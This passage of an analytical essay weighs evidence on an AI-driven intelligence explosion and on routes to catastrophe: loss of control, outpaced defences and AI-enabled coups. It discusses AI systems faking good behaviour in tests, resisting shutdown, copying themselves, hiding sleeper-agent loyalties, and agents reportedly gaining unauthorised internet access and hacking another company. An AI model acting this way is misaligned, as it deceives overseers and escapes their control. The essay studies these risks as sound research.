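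But the tenth of the work that AI can't do may shrink. If it shrinks to a hundredth, the limit on the speedup rises from ten times to a hundred times. Whether the acceleration continues depends on whether this share shrinks fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli's model is an attempt to answer that question.

His model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. The number of people and chips stays fixed. As before, λ is the gain from adding research effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For an explosion, two conditions must hold:

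- **Efficiency:** λη > β. Here η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%.
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β. Here μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when technology rises by 1%. In this model σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI does its own tasks more and more efficiently, but progress is held up by the tasks humans still do. If only the capability condition holds, AI takes over more and more tasks, but they all share the same chips, so each task gets less computing power.

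Allowing some substitution between tasks raises the limit well above what Amdahl's law implies. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all and AI does 90% of them, research can rise to ten times what people could do alone, as in the ten-month project. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 370 times. This figure assumes unlimited AI labour, so it is a ceiling rather than a prediction.

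To estimate the two conditions, Tadepalli turns each into a ratio that has to exceed 1, and he calls these the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The efficiency returns are his version of r, which he estimates at the 1.07 given earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the share of AI research that only humans can do is shrinking. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks from which to measure this, so he uses time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time. On METR's tests, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to increased compute. He then uses 96 tasks from the same tests to estimate how work is distributed between short and long tasks. On his central estimate,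 each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that it couldn't do before.

This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The condition therefore seems to hold by a wide margin, although it fails for some values in the interval. The median in his simulations is lower, at 2.01, because the ranges he allows for task substitution and the distribution of task lengths extend further below his central values than above them.

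I would trust this less than the efficiency estimate, if anything, despite its larger margin.

METR chose the 96 tasks to test models, and they aren't a sample of AI researchers' daily work. The method also assumes that a task's difficulty depends on its length, so that a model with a long enough time horizon can do any shorter task. But choosing a good research direction may take an expert five minutes and still be the last thing AI learns to do well.

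Tadepalli's simulations came out like this:

| Conditions that held | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because it reflects the ranges he chose. It also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

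The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied can't appear, and adding it would turn some of the explosions into slowdowns. Other omissions make explosions look less likely. AI never takes over all the research in the model, which treats an AI system with much better judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker. A more robust result is that the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. On this evidence, slow progress in making AI more efficient is more likely to stop an explosion than tasks only humans can do.

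### Data, and acceleration in only some fields

Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have.

Post-training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly gets round this. Much of AI research is also checkable, since an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, though, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

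A shortage of data might therefore restrict an acceleration to certain fields without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at optimising code and proving theorems while improving much more slowly at messier work.

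They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of the original, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

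### Long training runs and physical limits

A training run of three months or more delays the next model however quickly AI researchers think. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. A company could keep improving one model through post-training, without repeating the long first stage. It could also train more efficiently. A fourfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to about three weeks for the same result. But a company in a race may prefer to use the full three months to get a better model, so runs might not get shorter in practice. Ord's analysis of generation times showed that a minimum length for each round prevents infinite growth but still allows very fast growth.

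Physical limits are certain to stop the acceleration eventually. Thorstad's main example is computer chips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Smaller transistors are harder to make, and packing more of them together produces heat that is difficult to remove. These are serious obstacles to better hardware, but a software-driven explosion uses existing chips.

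Whether better software can sustain the acceleration depends on how much room for improvement is left. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the software has to become about 370 times as good before progress is ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance in pre-training fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software has therefore already made more than a 370-fold improvement once, so another is conceivable, but nobody knows whether the easiest gains are already gone.

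### Could money buy a way round the shortage of chips?

All these models of a software-driven explosion hold the number of chips fixed. But better AI earns companies money, which they spend on more chips and data. This creates more feedback loops, which could sustain an acceleration even if software alone couldn't.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed such combinations in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper tabulates how strongly each input, such as software or experimental compute, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth becomes explosive only if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number summarising these effects, exceeds 1.

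Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they could keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues report that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks resist automation.

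These loops would be slower than the software one. Factories and power stations take years to build, and people may not want them nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. So a shortage of chips is more likely to delay this kind of acceleration than to prevent it.

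### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the uncertainty about individual bottlenecks by measuring the strength of the whole feedback loop. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A software-driven explosion requires this, but a self-sustaining acceleration can still be too slow to compress years of progress into months.

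In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Research effort here includes chips as well as people.
2. The response of research effort to more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
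3. The response of AI capability to better algorithms. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The missing number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

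To roughly estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over the period hides any recent increase. The threshold is uncertain too. The required gain would be only about 8% per point if the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and about 19% if it were 0.8. The calculation is a reasonable argument that the loop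 doesn't yet sustain itself, but a modest change in one input would reverse that conclusion.

Better answers would have to come largely from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public figures for spending on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level we can't tell how large the share is.

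The best test of the experiment bottleneck would be to randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, but that is expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, compute and labour are probably complements.

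### Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

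Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough figures imply a loop a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. Different estimates of how much AI helps could explain most of the gap. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean that 16 points on the index had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That reading isn't unreasonable, since technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and such reports may be too high.

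Naam also argues that there is no sign of a runaway acceleration. Its absence is good evidence against a self-sustaining loop today, but weaker evidence about the future. In Tadepalli's model, AI can become enormously efficient at its own tasks and still add little to overall progress while people do an essential part of the work. Both sceptics and believers in an intelligence explosion should therefore expect slow progress at that stage. Progress has also sped up on some measures. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023. The estimate Tadepalli uses attributes more than half of that growth to additional compute, so these figures don't show that the software loop caused the speed-up.

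Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He is right about the resources, but the models already include this through β. If r is below 1, better AI would only slow the decline in pace, as he suggests.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, similarly argues that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This is the stepping-on-toes effect. A constant amount of duplication lowers λ, which slows an explosion and may bring r below 1. The objection is stronger if duplication gets worse as the number of agents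 grows, because Jones's equation keeps λ constant and would then overstate what a workforce of millions could do.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines surpass the most intelligent people by as much as people surpass mice, which is more extreme than a few years of progress in a few months. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite human population by 2026.

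The estimates of r are not extraordinary evidence, so this is a strong objection to confidence in Bostrom's curve. It is a weaker objection to predicting a temporary acceleration. The population model failed completely in the end, but the world's population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

His argument that good ideas get harder to find is less damaging than it first appears. He points out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold.

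The figure overstates what researchers alone achieved, because the effort included spending on equipment. Even so, a field's research productivity can fall sharply while its returns are well above 1. Chips couldn't do chip research, so progress in that field didn't explode. Thorstad is right that a problem's difficulty doesn't depend on who is working on it, but the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the workforce.

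He also says that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. That is true if the bottleneck never eases and nothing can replace it. The bottom of the first table shows this case, where σ is zero, and the frontier-experiments estimate can't rule it out. His claim is less convincing for human-only tasks, since AI keeps taking over more of them.

His last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. The choice of scale doesn't affect Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If each point on an index stands for a smaller improvement, better algorithms add more points but each point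 adds less to research, and the two effects cancel out.

That answers the objection as it applies to the speed of research, but leaves open the question Thorstad draws from it of why a system with thousands of times more computing power or better software should have correspondingly more power over the world. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

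## How could rapid AI progress lead to catastrophe?

An AI system that does research a hundred times faster than people can't hurt anyone until it or someone using it acts on the world.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, describes a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 is squeezed into ten years. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. People still think at their old speed, as though they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If their thinking had sped up as much as everything else, history would have taken the same course, only faster. In the compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took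 part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would struggle to make good decisions in time at such a pace, not that it would be worse overall than the ordinary one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a related point about the gap between AI systems' capabilities and people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap can widen while safeguards still have plenty of margin, and it can be unsafe even if it stays the same.

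Most accounts of how rapid AI progress could lead to catastrophe describe one of three routes: people lose control of AI systems, new dangers arrive faster than defences against them, or a small group uses obedient AI to seize power. Each route also requires its own conditions beyond rapid progress.

### Losing control of AI systems

Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid and a flaw in its aims makes it supply only one of two towns during storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers would notice and fix it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives this as an example of misalignment that poses no threat to humanity's future. The system would be far more worrying if it hacked into other computers to plan the supply better, or resisted the engineers' attempts to remove it.

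A catastrophe by this route requires a system that has harmful aims, can plan and act over long periods, and has access to resources or critical systems. People must also fail to correct it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known explicit version of this argument. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

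Carlsmith asked whether six premises would hold by 2070, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but which still look attractive to use | 40% |
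| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over $1 trillion in total | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

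The first two premises seem much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since developers already give AI agents research tasks that take experts hours or days. If both were certain and the other four estimates stayed the same, the product of all six would be almost 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can prevent power-seeking and whether people could stop it once it had started.

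Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit those. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might also help a lot. However, developers select systems for good scores without directly controlling or fully understanding their aims, and a system might behave well in tests in order to be released. Careless developers might also release a system they knew was risky.

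The speed of progress matters most for the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would not come close to ending human control. Carlsmith would expect recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans after such an event. Societies have shown this kind of restraint before. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and societies have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons.

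Such corrections take time. In an intelligence explosion, people would have less experience of small failures before they faced large ones, and a lead of a few months would give the most advanced systems a much larger advantage than it would at an ordinary pace of progress. Correction could also fail without an intelligence explosion. If safe systems cost more or work less well than risky ones, cautious companies fall behind. A system with long-term aims might also cooperate for years because resisting openly wasn't yet worth the risk of revealing those aims.

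### Why a flawed aim might lead to power-seeking

The argument depends on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it wouldn't start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after learning what people mean by "good".

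The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Intelligence and decent aims might still tend to go together in practice, a point Carlsmith says he first heard from Chalmers. So the thesis removes one reason to assume that a very intelligent system would be benevolent, but it doesn't imply that the system's aims will be harmful.

The second idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different aims. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and knowledge. A system is also less likely to achieve its aim if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. Bostrom's list of these steps, which builds on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, consists of self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, improving one's own abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources.

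OpenAI saw a very simple case of resource-gathering when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them. The experiment is good evidence that resource-gathering can appear without any direct reward for it. It provides little evidence about whether developers could prevent this behavior, because nobody was trying to.

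Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, doesn't think intelligence leads to a wish for power. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people's drive to dominate comes from their evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

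That reply doesn't answer the best version of LeCun's point, which is that evolution often rewarded power-seeking, whereas developers can train against it. Carlsmith accepts that this might turn out to be fairly easy. He is less persuaded by the observation that most people don't seem very hungry for power. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, he says, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it, and a very capable system might get it easily.

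The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control relies on general intelligence, the broad ability people have, which includes thinking about which aims are worth pursuing. The claim that intelligence can go with any aim relies on instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever aim one already has. A system with general intelligence might reject a harmful aim, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never become powerful enough to escape.

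Carlsmith's version largely avoids this problem, because it requires only planning and superior skill at some tasks that bring power. A system could be a brilliant hacker and strategist without questioning its aims. Even if it could question an aim, it might not give it up, because the standards it used to judge the aim might also be flawed. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against Good's original argument, because Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including moral reasoning.

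In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises what seems a more serious difficulty. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many kinds of systems achieve their aims, that such systems would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

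Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that training will produce such extreme aims. Many of the standard examples come from very simple systems, such as one that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which ended up collecting keys and ignoring the chests. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

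Thorstad also considers attempts to prove the point mathematically. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows, roughly, that in a simplified model most possible aims favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad argues that such results don't establish the extreme claim either, because developers don't pick aims at random, so what most possible aims favour is a poor guide to what training produces.

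Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't show how far a system would go to get it. His GPT-4o example is weaker, because it shows that the model can recognise an acceptable answer, not how a more capable system would act during weeks of work with little supervision. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, got unauthorised internet access and hacked another company. This incident falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, but understanding ordinary morality evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

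### Dangers that speed up more than their remedies

AI could make both viruses and vaccines quicker to design. It would do much less to speed up manufacturing a vaccine and giving it to people, whereas a virus spreads by itself.

A made-up example shows how this opens a gap. Suppose a terrorist group needs 20 months to design a new pathogen. A government that starts at the same time needs 10 months to design a vaccine and another 10 to make it and vaccinate people, so both finish together. Now suppose AI makes all design work ten times faster. The pathogen is ready in two months. The vaccine takes one month to design, but making and delivering it still takes ten, so people are unprotected for nine months even though both sides have become faster.

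Some of the delay is institutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US medicines regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory committee meetings. The meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and they suggest this rule may have been one reason.

The gap between attack and defence varies by field. Chan and colleagues think that defence might keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. The danger also depends on the order in which new abilities arrive. A model that can help design pathogens is more dangerous if it appears before developers know how to prevent misuse.

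Weapons could create a similar imbalance. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into one large aircraft hangar, and they note that attacking with a swarm of drones currently costs much less than defending against one. Even a defensive invention can be destabilising. If one nuclear power were about to get an effective missile shield, its rivals might feel pressure to strike first.

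This route leads to catastrophe only if somebody uses the dangerous technology or releases it by accident, and the defence is too late or too weak. Physical delays can also hold up attackers, who may need laboratories and materials, and whose early experiments may fail. But defenders have to protect billions of people from an attacker who may need only one successful release.

Defenders can do much of the slow work beforehand. If the government in the example had factories and clinics ready, and could make and deliver the vaccine in one month instead of ten, the vaccine would again be ready at the same time as the pathogen. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stocks of protective equipment, systems for detecting new pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces. These measures are more useful against threats people can foresee than against technologies nobody has thought of yet.

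### How obedient AI could help people seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. They can refuse, strike or change sides, which limits what any ruler can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit by making it possible to replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person.

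The clearest danger is in the armed forces. If autonomous weapons and robots replaced soldiers, a head of state could push for machines that put his orders above the law. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Afterwards, AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and the new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

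Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to the systems that an army buys. If AI had already replaced most of the company's staff, perhaps no other human would know. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments that built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. The experiments show that the basic idea works, but not that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of development and military testing.

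A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack others' weapons. This danger depends most directly on an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two countries' economies grow along the same path, but one is always a year behind. If both grow exponentially, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's stays constant. If their growth rates keep rising, the ratio increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). An economy one unit of time ahead is e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

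The prospect of such a lead could be dangerous even if no intelligence explosion happened. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage might threaten or attack the rival first, and its estimate of how close the rival was could be wrong.

This route requires AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials or top strategists, a person willing to abuse it, and the failure of everyone who might stop that person. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try, though they think a typical culprit would start out wanting much less power. Plans that rely on replacing people also require governments and armies to hand over essential jobs to AI. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about this but think competition could rush them. This handover may be the least certain step, because if an army kept human soldiers in enough key posts,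 its leaders would still need those soldiers' cooperation.

Aligning AI systems wouldn't prevent a coup of this kind, because an aligned system might serve a would-be dictator. If alignment had failed without anyone noticing, the plotters might seize power and then lose it to their own AI systems, so a coup and a loss of control could be parts of the same catastrophe.

Chan and colleagues note that the spread of similar AI to rival companies and countries could help preserve checks on power. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher when one developer is far ahead, but still consider it serious when several are about equally capable.

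### What would human extinction require?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential outcomes: the death of every human, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation that leaves no viable human future, and a permanent loss of human influence over where civilisation is going. People often use "existential risk" to mean only the first, but in the third, people might survive and even prosper. An argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why efforts to stop the disaster would fail and why nobody anywhere on Earth would survive and adapt.

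In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. The team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe them out, and examined three familiar threats. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results.

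Nuclear war was the least likely to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

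Ordinary climate change would also leave people somewhere to live, at least near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Somebody would have to produce that amount without governments detecting and stopping them.

In all of these cases, the team concluded that AI would need four things:

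1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. But the team couldn't rule out extinction, and he thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

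The fourth requirement is especially hard to meet now, because AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. An intelligence explosion in software wouldn't change that by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots with little human labour. That would remove AI's dependence on people, but they expect it to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

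The first requirement may be less strict than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. AI systems that expanded industry to that scale could make the Earth uninhabitable for people without aiming to kill anyone. The example is remote, and people would already have to be powerless to stop the expansion. But it shows that the RAND team's conclusion about accidents, which covers the three threats it studied, may not hold in a world that AI already controlled.

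Permanent disempowerment would be easier to bring about than extinction, because it wouldn't require killing everyone, including people in isolated villages. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only disempowerment, so evidence that extinction would be very difficult does little to weaken his argument.

### Is an explosion necessary?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that advanced AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Companies and armies have strong reasons to build general systems that act on their own. Such systems might seek resources for the reasons already given. One with internet access could copy itself onto other computers and become very hard to shut down. She also doubted that slower progress would keep people in control, because institutions might fail to keep up with an AI that reached human-level ability over months or even years.

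Carlsmith's argument likewise applies without an intelligence explosion. Faster progress would make correction harder, but developers could also repeatedly fail to fix a known problem while their systems slowly become more capable.

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control even without a rogue AI system. Governments and companies have partly served human interests because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they need people less. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Each step could look sensible at the time, but together they could leave people with no practical way to regain their influence.

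In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one author says that disempowerment and extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually, and could be more likely than not. The argument for the gradual version doesn't by itself justify such a high probability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can hand over decisions without permanently losing power. They might keep the right to overrule AI systems, the means to replace them and institutions capable of changing course. Anyone making the argument has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail, and why voters wouldn't object while they still had influence.

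A slow process would give people more chances to notice and reverse it, but it might produce no single disaster alarming enough to make them act. An intelligence explosion would probably be much easier for people inside AI companies to notice, though it would leave everyone less time to respond.

### How to combine the probabilities

Carlsmith's method of multiplying probabilities is reasonable for a single chain of events, but it is easy to misuse. Suppose loss of control has five conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it. Multiplying gives about 3%, but this isn't the overall chance of catastrophe because there are other routes to it.

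Suppose outpaced defences have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a seizure of power has a 4% chance, and the third route has a 3% chance. If the three routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 11.5%. If no two can happen together, it is 12%. If the other two happen only when defences also fail, it is 5%. The total can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of all three chances.

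Within one route, treating linked conditions as independent can cause a large error. Imagine a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion. If it happens, safety tests and government action each have an 80% chance of failing. If it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Overall, each has a 20% chance of failing, so someone who treated the failures as independent would put the chance of both at 4%. The true figure is 13%, because an intelligence explosion makes both failures more likely. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, but he warns that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe if those premises had come true.

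He also says that his total is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. That holds only if the six estimates are sound. An estimate made by multiplying probabilities can also be too high if it omits a condition or takes one for granted. For example, someone who lists four conditions for loss of control and gives each a 60% chance gets 13%. The 13% depends on the assumption that a misaligned system would seek enough power to disempower everyone, which Thorstad says nobody has established. If the chance of that is only 10%, the result falls to 1.3%.

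## How much AI research can today's systems do on their own?

The first condition for catastrophe is that AI systems can do most AI research, including choosing and judging experiments. As of late 2026, they write most of the code at some leading companies and can carry out well-specified experiments faster than people. They are much worse at deciding what is worth investigating and at noticing that a project has failed.

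It is hard to measure how far today's systems are from fully automating AI research. Outside testers mostly use tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are the tasks AI does best. AI companies can observe their own research, but they choose which figures to publish.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and then giving the same tasks to the model. The model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

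A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish in much less than 12 hours. A 50% chance of success is also too low for work that nobody will check.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
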